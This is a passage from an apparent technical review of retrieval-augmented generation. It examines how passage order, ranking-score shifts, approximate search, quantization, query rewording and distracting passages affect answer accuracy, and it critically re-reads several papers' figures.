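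The evidence for this account is reasonable but incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, so its representation of each passage can use information from all the others. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the prompt was no longer than its training texts. But Flan-UL2 was also trained differently from the other models. Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to ignore position, which removed the dip in accuracy for middle passages but left accuracy higher for passages near the end. Shrinking the step between tokens in the rotary encoding evened this out. In the original model, though, the same change deepened the dip, so distance isn't the only cause.

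Position matters more when passages are hard to tell apart. Ma and colleagues describe the attention score of a passage d in slot s as the sum of a content part and a position part:

score = β · c(d) + u(s)

Suppose the content part is 5 for the gold passage, 4.8 for the outdated near-miss and 1 for a passage about visiting hours, and the best slot adds 0.5 while the worst adds nothing. If the gold passage is in the worst slot and the near-miss is in the best, the near-miss scores 5.3 and the gold passage scores 5. The passage about visiting hours can't score above 1.5 in any slot. In the 20 attention components of Vicuna-7B that focused most on the gold passage, the position part was 1.15 times as large as the content part.

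Fine-tuning can also give a model a position bias. Ma and colleagues trained copies of Vicuna-7B on the same questions and reference answers, with the gold passage in a random slot each time. The copy trained with distractors in random order scored 62.2% with the gold passage first and 65.3% with it last. The copy trained with the most convincing distractors at the top scored 53.3% and 67.5%. This makes sense because convincing passages near the top of the ranked training data were often distractors, so the model learned to discount them. Training on real search results would probably produce a weaker bias, since a good retriever also puts gold passages near the top.

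### Stable-RAG's test of all 120 orders

*Stable-RAG* traces the effect of passage order through the layers of a model. It gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B five retrieved passages in all 120 possible orders and recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token for each order, just before the model began its answer. It then plotted these states in two dimensions, coloured by the answer the model went on to give. In the plotted examples, states that led to different answers are mixed together in the early layers and form separate groups in the later ones.

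They checked this on 10,000 questions. For each question, they clustered the 120 states, took the answer from the state nearest the centre of each cluster, and compared it with the answers from the rest of the cluster. For Llama-3-8B, the match, measured by F1, rose from 69.3 at layer 8 to 81.3 at layer 16 and 83.9 at layer 32, the last. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 77.9 at layer 8 to 87.6 at the last layer.

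These scores are inflated for two reasons. If all 120 orders lead to the same answer, any way of sorting them gets a perfect score, so stable questions raise the average at every layer. The last layer must also show some separation, because the model computes its next token directly from that state. The rise between layers is more informative, and suggests that in Llama-3-8B the order of the passages has largely determined the answer by about halfway through the network.

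The paper reports what it calls the perturbation success rate for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with the gold passage fixed in one of five positions and the order of the other passages varied. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 50.8% with the gold passage first, 71.4% with it second, 81.9% third, 85.5% fourth and 84.4% fifth.

The paper defines this rate as the "proportion of successful document-order perturbations to produce hallucination results", which could mean the share of all tested orders that gave a wrong answer or the share of questions for which at least one order did. The paper also doesn't report how many orders were tested per question, and a worst-case rate depends on that number. With the gold passage fixed, there are 24 possible orders of the other four.

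Other figures in the paper fit better if the rates are shares of questions than if they are shares of single orders. RetRobust, an earlier training method used for comparison, has rates that average 74.8% across the five positions. If these were shares of single orders, a model trained this way would be right only about 25% of the time when the gold passage was at a random position in the prompt. But the same method got 38.1% of Natural Questions right with randomly shuffled passages, even counting questions for which the search had found no gold passage. The two tests used different retrievers, but that can't explain the gap, because the retriever in the shuffling test was the weaker one for this method.

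On this reading, 50.8% means that Llama-3-8B answered about half the questions wrong in at least one order, even with the gold passage first. That is still a serious failing, but it doesn't mean that a user would get a wrong answer half the time because of the order. The count may also include questions the model got wrong in every order, where the order made no difference.

The position of the question in the prompt may also contribute to the high rates for later positions. *Stable-RAG* puts the question before the passages, so the first passage is next to the question. Liu and colleagues put the question after the passages in their main test. The apparent preference for the first passage could therefore be partly a preference for the passage nearest the question.

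### Order in a complete retrieval system

Both *Stable-RAG* and the 2023 experiment guaranteed a gold passage. A real search may return none or several, often alongside convincing distractors. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations using Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things.

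In a controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B read one gold passage and four weak distractors. Its accuracy followed a shallow U, at 80.8%, 79.0%, 79.2%, 79.9% and 82.7% as the gold passage moved from first to fifth. A distractor counted as hard if it lacked the answer but, read alone, made the model attempt one with a probability above 80%. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy, averaged over the same gold positions, by about 6 points when the hard distractor was in the middle and about 7 when it was last. Both drops were larger than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst positions for the gold passage.

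The distractor's position mattered in the same way as the gold passage's. When the prompt contained no gold passage, a hard distractor led the model to answer 36% to 44% of the time at the beginning or end of the prompt, but 28% to 34% of the time in the middle.

Hard distractors were common. An embedding retriever returned at least one in its top ten for 62.8% of questions, or 65.5% with a reranker, compared with 50.5% for BM25. The better search methods found more gold passages but also more passages that resembled them. These percentages depend on Qwen 2.5 7B, which the team used to classify the distractors, and a stronger model might find fewer of them hard.

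The team then put the top five passages into the prompt in five different ways. They kept the ranked order, reversed it so that the best passage was closest to the question, or shuffled it. They also tried two orders based on the controlled tests: one put the top-ranked passages where the model made best use of a gold passage, and the other put them where a distractor did least harm. The accuracy in percent, with the embedding retriever and reranker, was:

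| Model | Ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Best slots for gold | Safest slots for distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No strategy differed significantly from shuffling, except in one case with ten passages. Using the embedding retriever without a reranker, Qwen scored 71.0% with the best slots for gold and 68.9% with shuffling. The results allow 56 comparisons with shuffling across both prompt sizes, so one significant difference could easily be chance.

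According to Cuconasu and colleagues, reordering strategies fail because a good slot helps a distractor as much as a gold passage. In the observatory example, the search ranks the correct passage A first and the outdated passage B second. For Qwen, the best slots for a gold passage were the fifth and then the first, so the strategy that gives top-ranked passages the best slots puts A fifth and B first, which favours both. The strategy meant to limit distraction puts A third and B second, which disadvantages both. A rule that uses only rank can't separate the two passages because the search ranks them so closely.

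This explanation is plausible, but the controlled test suggests that there was little to gain from reordering anyway. Qwen averaged 80.3% over the five positions and reached 82.7% at the best one, so always putting the gold passage in the best position would have gained only about 2.4 points over random placement. The same limit probably applies to other reordering methods for this model and prompt length. Cuconasu and colleagues mention one that puts the top-ranked passages at the favoured ends of the prompt, and another that runs the model twice, sorting the passages before the second run by the attention they received in the first.

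*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also found little effect of position in short prompts. It estimates how much each passage contributed to an answer. When the passages were shuffled, their contributions were spread evenly across positions on average. In ranked order, the first passages contributed more, but they were also likely to be the most relevant, so their larger contributions aren't good evidence of a preference for early text.

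### Why the findings differ

The results disagree most sharply on two closely related models, and model size can't explain the difference because both have 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B varied by less than one point across the five strategies Cuconasu and colleagues tested, while Llama-3-8B had perturbation success rates of 50.8% to 85.5%.

Most of the gap probably comes from comparing averages with worst cases. Suppose that, with the gold passage fixed in one position, a model gets 16% of questions right in all 24 orders of the other passages, 30% wrong in all of them, and each of the remaining 54% wrong in only three. Then 84% of questions have at least one failure, close to *Stable-RAG*'s rate for the fifth position. But average accuracy is 63%, and two random shuffles would give almost the same accuracy. *Stable-RAG*'s averages support this explanation. Shuffling the passages lowered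 accuracy by 0.3 to 5.7 points across seven trained or adjusted versions of Llama-3-8B, depending on the version and the question set.

The number of orders tested matters for the same reason. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five arrangements and reported the average accuracy of each, so their results don't include failures in other orders. Cao and colleagues reported high scores for robustness to order, but they tested only three orders.

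The averages of Cuconasu and colleagues may hide many flipped answers. Qwen got 1,028 of 1,500 questions right with the passages in ranked order and 1,065 with them shuffled. By the usual test, a difference of 37 is not significant only if at least about 356 answers, nearly a quarter of the total, flipped between right and wrong. This assumes the team tested all 1,500 questions together. If they tested each question set separately, fewer flips would be enough.

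The choice of questions also affects the results, because passage order can't matter much when a model already knows the answer. Without any passages, Llama 3.3 70B got 92.2% of TriviaQA right and averaged about 72% over the three question sets. With five passages it averaged about 75%, so retrieval added only around three points that order could affect. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged about 44% without passages and roughly 70% with them, and its results also varied most between orders. The three smaller models showed stronger position effects on PopQA than on the other two sets, as one would expect if they are less likely to have memorized its answers. The small average effects of order may therefore not carry over to a company's internal documents, which a model is unlikely to have memorized.

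In recent tests, larger models are generally less sensitive to passage order. Li and colleagues found a clear improvement between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but little consistent change above 30 billion. *Stable-RAG* likewise reports lower rates for larger Qwen3 models, though none were free of the problem. In 2023, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters favoured only late passages, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion showed the U-shaped pattern.

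Differences in grading may explain some of the remaining gap. On Natural Questions without passages, *Stable-RAG* reports a score of 25.2% for Llama-3-8B, while Cuconasu and colleagues report 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models are too similar for a difference in knowledge to be the main cause. *Stable-RAG* asked for answers of a couple of words and checked whether they contained the reference answer, while Cuconasu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the meaning. If the perturbation success rate also relies on matching the reference wording, some of the hallucinations it counts may be correct answers that are worded differently.

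## What happens when the ranking scores shift?

Most generators don't receive the retriever's scores, so a changed score matters only if it changes the list of passages. Reordering the passages already in the prompt usually has a small effect on average accuracy. Changing which passages make the top k can be more serious because it can remove the only gold passage.

*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) supports this distinction. It rounded the retriever's numbers to fewer and fewer bits while keeping the same generator. Answer accuracy held up at 3 bits but not at 2, and the paper attributes the drop to relevant passages that the search no longer found. But rounding can change both which passages are retrieved and their order, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two effects.

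Designers could include the scores in the prompt, but there seems to be little published evidence on what models do with them. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) numbered the documents in their prompts but left out the scores. Numbering reveals the ranking only if the model treats the list as ranked, and in the lost-in-the-middle experiment, telling models that the order was random changed their accuracy only slightly. Some rerankers produce no scores. The language-model rerankers in *FRESCO* (2026), for instance, are prompted to return only the passage numbers in order of relevance.

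### The chance of a swap

Suppose passage A scores Δ higher than passage B, and some change in the system adds a random error to each score. B overtakes A when

error(B) − error(A) > Δ

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their variances add, so the difference has standard deviation σ√2. The chance of a swap is then

P(swap) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

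where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When Δ and σ are both 0.01, the chance is 24%. When the gap is 0.03, it is under 2%.

The same score errors can be a serious problem or no problem, depending on where the cut falls. In the observatory example, passage A, which names Calder, scores 0.83, and the outdated passage B, which names Reeve, scores 0.82. If k = 1 and σ = 0.01, the generator gets B instead of A about 24% of the time. If k = 2, A drops out only if both B and C overtake it. The chance of that is below 0.3%, because C scores 0.04 less than A. If k = 3, the cut falls between C and D, whose scores differ by 0.15, so a swap there is practically impossible.

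The formula can overstate the risk for near-copies. A and B have almost the same wording, so a change in the embedding model would probably shift both scores in the same direction, and the shared part of the shift cancels out. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, the chance that B overtakes A falls from 24% to 1.3%. But a large store may have many passages just below the cut. If twenty of them are each 0.03 below A, the expected number that overtake it is 0.34, even though each has only a 1.7% chance.

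Another guarantee requires no probabilities. If no score moves by more than ε, the top-k set can't change as long as the score gap between ranks k and k+1 is larger than 2ε, because the upper passage can lose at most ε and the lower one can gain at most ε. *PAGR* (2026) proves this and recommends reporting the gap as a measure of robustness, but notes that a consistently biased retriever would pass such a test perfectly. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, derive the same condition but find that the gaps further down the list are usually far too small for it to be useful.

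### Approximate search

Comparing a question with every vector in a large store is slow, so most big systems use approximate search. *RAG-Stack* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main kinds of index. An inverted-file index groups the vectors into lists and searches only the few lists closest to the question. HNSW links the vectors into a graph and moves from one to the next toward the question. Both have a setting for how many candidates to examine, and examining fewer is faster but less accurate. Even when the index leaves scores unchanged, it can miss a passage, which has the same effect as scoring that passage too low to retrieve.

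The misses don't have to vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues got identical results from repeated builds with fixed random seeds, even when they searched on a graphics processor or divided the documents among four machines. But a repeatable search can miss the same gold passage every time, and their tests didn't include generated answers.

Leto and colleagues did measure answer accuracy. They distinguished search recall, the share of the true nearest passages that the fast search returns, from gold recall, the share of gold passages that it returns. With ten passages in the prompt, cutting search recall from 100% to 70% lowered gold recall only from 38.7% to 36.1% on ASQA and from 27.8% to 24.5% on Natural Questions. Answer accuracy also declined only slightly, and they concluded that designers can use faster, less accurate search with little harm to performance.

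This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the generators could answer many of the questions without retrieval. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B answered 46.7% correctly without passages and 56.8% with ten. If retrieval adds only ten points, losing about an eighth of the gold passages might lower accuracy by roughly one point, which is less than the margin of error of about two. The share of the model's statements that its cited passages supported fell more, from about 56% to 50%. The model may therefore have kept giving correct answers from its training while the evidence for them got worse.

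Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, report that answer quality barely changed on five question sets even when search recall fell to 40%. They explain that the search replaces the passages it misses with others that are almost as close to the question. That should do little harm when many passages contain the answer, but it could do harm when similarly close passages give different answers, as passages A and B do in the observatory example. The experiment measured quality with BERTScore, embedding similarity and a grade from a language model. The first two, as noted earlier, can miss a wrong detail.

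An earlier paper, *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), found instead that examining fewer candidates lowered answer accuracy. Part of the disagreement may arise because recall is averaged across questions. An index with 80% search recall could return four of the five nearest passages for every question, or all five for 80% of questions and none for the other 20%. *Towards Robustness* (2025) found that indexes with equal average recall can lead to different answer accuracy. In one of its tests, an inverted-file index with 80% recall did about as well as HNSW with 90%.

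### Compressed models and tied scores

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues reduced the weights of several embedding models to 4 bits and compared the search results with those from the original models on four document collections. They measured average search quality with nDCG@10, which counts relevant documents more the higher they rank in the top ten.

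| Embedding model | Fall in average search quality | Queries that lost a relevant document from the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 7.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 3.1% | 16.2% |
| BGE-large | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| E5-large-v2 | 7.6% | 21.6% |

Most of the losses do not show in the average because some queries gain a relevant document while others lose one, just as flipped answers can offset each other in average accuracy. A query that loses a relevant document may still have others in its top five, so the last column does not estimate how many answers would change.

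Many of the swaps are harmless. *Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (2026) tested an approximate index with 8-bit compression. For queries with few relevant neighbours, the index returned 76% of the true nearest passages but 90% of the relevant ones, so the passages it missed were mostly irrelevant. But *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), which used only 50 queries, found that 8-bit compression reduced retrieval quality by 8% to 18%, while HNSW without compression did as well as exact search in the top ten and twenty.

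Low precision can also turn different scores into ties. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so scores of 0.831 and 0.832 both become 0.832. When such a tie falls at the cut, the tie-break decides which passage is kept, as in word-based search. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) calculated the best and worst results that different tie-breaks could produce in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*. On a set of Wikipedia questions, nDCG@10 for one Qwen3 reranker could vary by 25.6 points. Doing only the final scoring step in 32-bit numbers reduced this range to 1.1 points. The ranges for the other four models were between 1 and 5 points before this fix. A system with a fixed tie-breaking rule would get the same result each time, somewhere between the best and worst cases.

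Some scoring systems produce far more ties. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), an OpenAI system gave a score of exactly 0 to 97% of the pairs in one test set and 78% in another. Across 100 random ways of breaking the ties, the number of relevant passages in the top five varied for 12 queries in the first set and 9 in the second.

### New retrievers, rerankers and thresholds

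A new embedding model changes the scores too much for the swap formula to be a good guide. The models that Wang and colleagues compared shared only about half of their top 50 documents. Leto and colleagues raised Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions with five passages from 51.4% to 61.9% by replacing BGE with ColBERT, which compares texts word by word. Approximate search had a much smaller effect in the same paper.

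The effect of a reranker depends on how many candidates it receives. If it re-sorts only the k passages the retriever chose, it can change only their order. If it re-sorts fifty and keeps five, it can bring in a gold passage from far down the list or push one out.

Some systems use a score threshold instead of or in addition to a fixed k, so the scores matter as well as their order. With a threshold of 0.75, passages A, B and C reach the generator. If a new embedding model lowers every score by 0.10 and keeps the order, none of them do, and the generator has to answer without retrieved evidence. A top-three rule would still return all three. Designers therefore need to reset the threshold whenever they change the embedding model.

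A threshold is less sensitive to independent errors, though, because only the passage's score is uncertain. A passage that scores m above the threshold drops out with probability Φ(−m/σ). If m and σ are both 0.01, this is 16%, compared with 24% for a swap between two passages with the same gap. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes a softer cut, the inflated top-k, which also keeps passages that nearly tie at the boundary. With k = 1 and a wide enough margin, it would keep both A and B, so the generator could compare their dates but would also have two names to choose from.

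### Typos and rewordings

Scores also change when people ask the same question in different words. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this in more than 1,092 experiments with four retrievers and three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the biomedical set BioASQ. GPT-4o made them more formal, more ambiguous or more long-winded, and a program added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words. Each question had five versions for each kind of change.

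They first tested the retrievers alone. The table gives the average percentage of relevant passages that reached the top five for two of the retrievers:

| Questions and retriever | Original | Formal | Long-winded | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
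| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that word-based retrievers such as BM25 handle typos better and embedding retrievers handle extra words better. The second claim fits these figures well, but the first is doubtful. With 25% typos on Natural Questions, BM25 lost fewer percentage points than BGE, but it started from a lower score, so it lost a larger share of that score (52%, against 47% for BGE). On BioASQ, BM25 lost more by both measures.

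The team then tested the generators alone, once without passages and once with only correct passages. Typos lowered accuracy a lot when the models had no passages, but correct passages restored most of the loss, especially with 10% typos. Ambiguous wording lowered accuracy in both tests. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because replacing "rapper" with "artist", as in one of the team's examples, can change the right answer.

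In the complete systems, accuracy on Natural Questions largely followed the retriever's results. On BioASQ, by contrast, with BGE and Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of long-winded wording on the final answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with its effect on retrieval, but 0.35 with its effect on the generator when the passages were correct. None of these correlations is strong. The highest correlation with retrieval for any system on either question set was 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation between questions.

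Both the retriever and the generator receive the altered question, so the complete-system results don't isolate the effect of changed scores. A cleaner test would use the altered question only for retrieval and give the generator the original question.

### When small changes matter

A small score change is most likely to do harm when the gold passage is close to the cutoff and no other passage in the prompt contains the answer. Leto and colleagues found that the median rank of gold documents was between 7 and 13, depending on the retriever and question set, so a cutoff at ten often falls near one. They also found that answers were much more accurate with one gold document in the prompt than with none, and that the gains levelled off once about half of the gold documents were included. Part of this pattern may arise because easy questions have evidence that is easy to find, but it suggests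 that losing one of several gold passages usually lowers accuracy much less than losing the only one.

Even serious losses on a few questions can have little effect on the average. Suppose 10% of questions have a single gold passage just above the cut, with Δ and σ both 0.01. Suppose also that accuracy on these questions is 85% with the passage and 47% without it, which is about what Mistral scores on Natural Questions with only gold passages and with none. The score errors would then lower overall accuracy by 0.10 × 0.24 × 38, or 0.9 points. If another 10% of questions have their gold passage just below the cut, the errors bring in as many gold passages as they remove, so average accuracy stays the same even though at least 1.8% of all answers flip. The same errors would make little difference to the other 80% of questions, whose gold passages are far from the cut or have a backup in the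 prompt.

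## Which irrelevant passages mislead a model most?

When a shift in scores pushes the gold passage out of the prompt, another passage takes its place, and the damage depends on what that passage contains. It may be about something else, or it may match the gold passage except for one decisive detail. The table gives examples for the question "Who is the director of the Velmora Observatory in 2025?", whose correct answer is Ines Calder.

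| Kind of passage | Example | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "The port of Dunmere exports timber and salt." | Nothing related |
| Same topic | "The Velmora Observatory opens to visitors on Friday evenings." | The right place, but no person |
| Same topic, with a name | "Hana Brandt is deputy director of the Velmora Observatory." | A person in another post |
| Denied answer | "Many people wrongly believe that Oskar Lindt is director of the Velmora Observatory." | A wrong name with a warning |
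| Near-miss, other entity | "Pavel Orsini has been director of the Velmora Planetarium since March 2024." | The director of another institution |
| Near-miss, outdated | "Tomas Reeve has been director of the Velmora Observatory since March 2017." | A former director |

Passages lower in the table generally mislead a model more, although the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The first two passages contain no name that a model could give as its answer, while the last two contain a wrong name in a sentence that closely matches the question.

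Real searches return such passages too. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee asked a model who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. One retrieved passage was about Yuval Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager who was a "first prize winner" in 2012, and the model named him instead of Wilhelm Röntgen.

The models in that experiment often answered even when the passages didn't contain the answer. Park and Lee had told them to reply "unanswerable" in that case. On Natural Questions items whose top five passages lacked the reference answer, GPT-4o-mini abstained 44% of the time and gave a wrong answer 54% of the time. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave a wrong answer 96% of the time. Gemma, a Google model of similar size, abstained on 52% of these items, but it also abstained on 29% of the questions that the passages did answer. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been right, since Park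 and Lee graded answers by substring match.

### Scoring a passage's power to distract

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, treat distraction as a matter of degree. They give a model one irrelevant passage and tell it to answer from that passage, or to reply NO-RESPONSE if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

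where P is the probability that the model abstains. The team reads this from the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model only has to process the prompt and doesn't have to write a reply. Suppose a model would abstain with probability 0.97 after reading about the observatory's visiting hours, but only 0.10 after reading that Tomas Reeve is director. The two passages then score 0.03 and 0.90.

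The score measures how likely the model is to answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the passage misled it. A passage also scores high if the model ignores the instruction and answers from its training data. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would raise the scores of all passages for the same question about equally, so their ranking wouldn't change. But some of their later tests use fixed cutoffs instead of rankings, and a uniform increase could still affect those results. Falcon-3-3B, one of the seven models they tested, often answered regardless of what the passage contained, so nearly every passage appeared highly distracting.

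### Retrieved and invented distractors

The team used 4,700 questions from four public datasets. They excluded any passage that contained the reference answer or that a separate model classified as supporting it, then looked for distractors in three ways.

They started with ordinary search, taking the highest-ranked irrelevant passage from an embedding retriever, with or without a reranker. They also built an "answer-skewed" retriever, which subtracts the embedding of the correct answer a from that of the question:

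skewed vector = E(q) − λ · E(a)

This search favours passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. At λ = 2, the results drifted off topic and had an average distracting effect of only 0.08. At λ = 0.5, they were almost the same as ordinary search results. The team therefore chose λ = 1.

Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractor:

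- A related-topic passage discusses the subject without giving the answer.
- A hypothetical passage gives a different answer that holds only in some other situation, such as ancient Rome.
- A negation mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it.
- A modal statement says that a wrong answer may be true.

Reranked search results were the most distracting on average, and related-topic passages were among the least. *Beyond Relevance*, a shorter account of the same work by Amiraz and colleagues, gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Reranked search supplied the most distracting passage, alone or tied, for 49.9% of questions, compared with 28.3% for negations and 12.2% for related-topic passages. But negations were the sole source of the most distracting passage for 10.4% of questions, and reranked search for only 5.5%. A test built only from search results would therefore miss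 some of the passages most likely to mislead, though those passages may be rare in a real document store.

The same passages tended to distract different models. The rank correlation between pairs of models was between 0.47 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that they ranked the passages identically. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. This is too strong for individual passages. The distracting effect of one invented passage, which denied that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

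The score does predict errors when the gold passage is present. The cutoff for a hard distractor was 0.8, as in the position experiments, and passages below 0.2 counted as weak. They put one distractor beside the gold passage for Natural Questions, tested both orders, and averaged the accuracy (in percent):

| Model | Gold only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor |
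|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

Larger models lost only slightly less. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.8 points less than a model about a ninth of its size. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because the team scored answers by substring match, which can count wrong answers as correct.

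### Why a better retriever can return worse distractors

A retriever gives high scores to passages that resemble the question or seem to answer it, and a generator gives more weight to passages whose content matches the question. A passage with a plausible wrong answer can therefore rank highly and strongly influence the reply. Amiraz and colleagues found that the average distracting effect of irrelevant passages decreased with rank from first place to twentieth. Adding a reranker increased the effect in the top five places.

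Suppose a store contains one gold passage, two near-misses that each score 0.9 for distraction, and hundreds of same-topic passages that each score 0.1. A weak retriever returns the gold passage, one near-miss and three same-topic passages, so the four irrelevant passages have an average score of 0.3. A better retriever returns the second near-miss in place of one same-topic passage, which raises the average to 0.5.

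*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) found that distractors from one retriever misled a model slightly more than those from another. Llama 2 7B was given the gold passage and one distractor. Its accuracy was 42.8% when the distractor came from Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled examples, and 40.7% when it came from ADORE, a retriever trained specifically to tell gold passages from convincing distractors.

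A stronger retriever may still be the better choice despite these results. The averages cover only the irrelevant passages, and a stronger retriever also finds more gold ones, as it did in the position experiments, where over 60% of questions had a hard distractor in the top ten. But higher recall may improve answers less than expected, so designers need to compare the final answers as well.

### Training on hard distractors

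Amiraz and colleagues also used the distractors to train Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training set had the same 800 questions from Natural Questions, with the correct answers and five passages per question. One set used ordinary search results and another used reranked results. In the third, half of the prompts had a gold passage and four hard distractors, and the other half had five hard distractors.

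The paper reports gains of up to 7.5 points over training on search results. But the gains depend heavily on the test prompts, as the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on other Natural Questions items shows (in percent):

| Training passages | Tested on ordinary search | Tested on reranked search | Tested on hard distractors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary search | 54.9 | 54.4 | 39.1 | 46.9 |
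| Reranked search | 53.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 51.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 |

Training on hard distractors gave the best overall score because prompts with hard distractors made up about half of the test, judging from the averages. On real search results, the larger model trained this way scored about three to five points below the best alternative. The smaller model benefited more widely, since training it on hard distractors beat both alternatives on TriviaQA and WebQuestions even with ordinary search results.

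Most of the improvement came on prompts without a gold passage. On Natural Questions, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.0% of these prompts correctly, compared with 21.0% for the best alternative. With a gold passage, it scored 59.8%, compared with 63.2% for the best alternative. The training rewarded the correct answer even when no passage contained it, so the model probably learned to rely more on what it already knew. That helps with trivia questions, but for questions about a company's internal documents, which the model knows nothing about, abstaining would usually be better.

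### Did random passages really help?

*The Power of Noise* became known for the surprising claim that random text can improve a model's accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues put randomly chosen Wikipedia passages before the gold passage, which came just before the question. With four random passages, the accuracy of MPT-7B rose from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama 2 7B fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage, but reached 58.6% with fourteen. Random passages only lowered the accuracy of Falcon 7B.

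They then replaced the guaranteed gold passage with Contriever's top four results. Adding fifteen random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Even strings of random words helped. They suggested retrieving a few documents and filling the remaining space with random ones. Their tentative explanation was that a model's attention sometimes concentrates on too few tokens, which damages the output, and that random text prevents this.

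Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then traced most of the benefit to the prompt and the length limit. The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or NO-RES if no document contained it. The software also stopped every reply at 15 tokens, and it left out the chat format that chat models learn in training. The team changed these settings one after another and measured accuracy in percent:

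| Set-up | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat format added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit also raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Five-token and NO-RES instructions also removed | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Llama 3 scored very low in the original set-up mainly because many of its replies were malformed. About 74% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and almost all of those were wrong. Adding random passages made malformed replies less common, so accuracy rose even though the passages contained nothing useful. With the final settings, adding fourteen random passages lowered accuracy in all five models tested, by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

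Of the five models, only Qwen 2.5 7B still gained from fourteen random passages when a different instruction let the models reply that they were unsure. Its score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%.

Mazuryk and colleagues also conclude that compressing the models to 4 bits, as the original paper did, didn't cause the effect. Their figures support this for MPT, which still gained more than ten points in 16-bit form, but not for Llama 2, which in the same comparison never did better with random passages than with the gold passage alone. Little of the effect now remains for the theory about attention to explain, although the team didn't test that theory by measuring attention.

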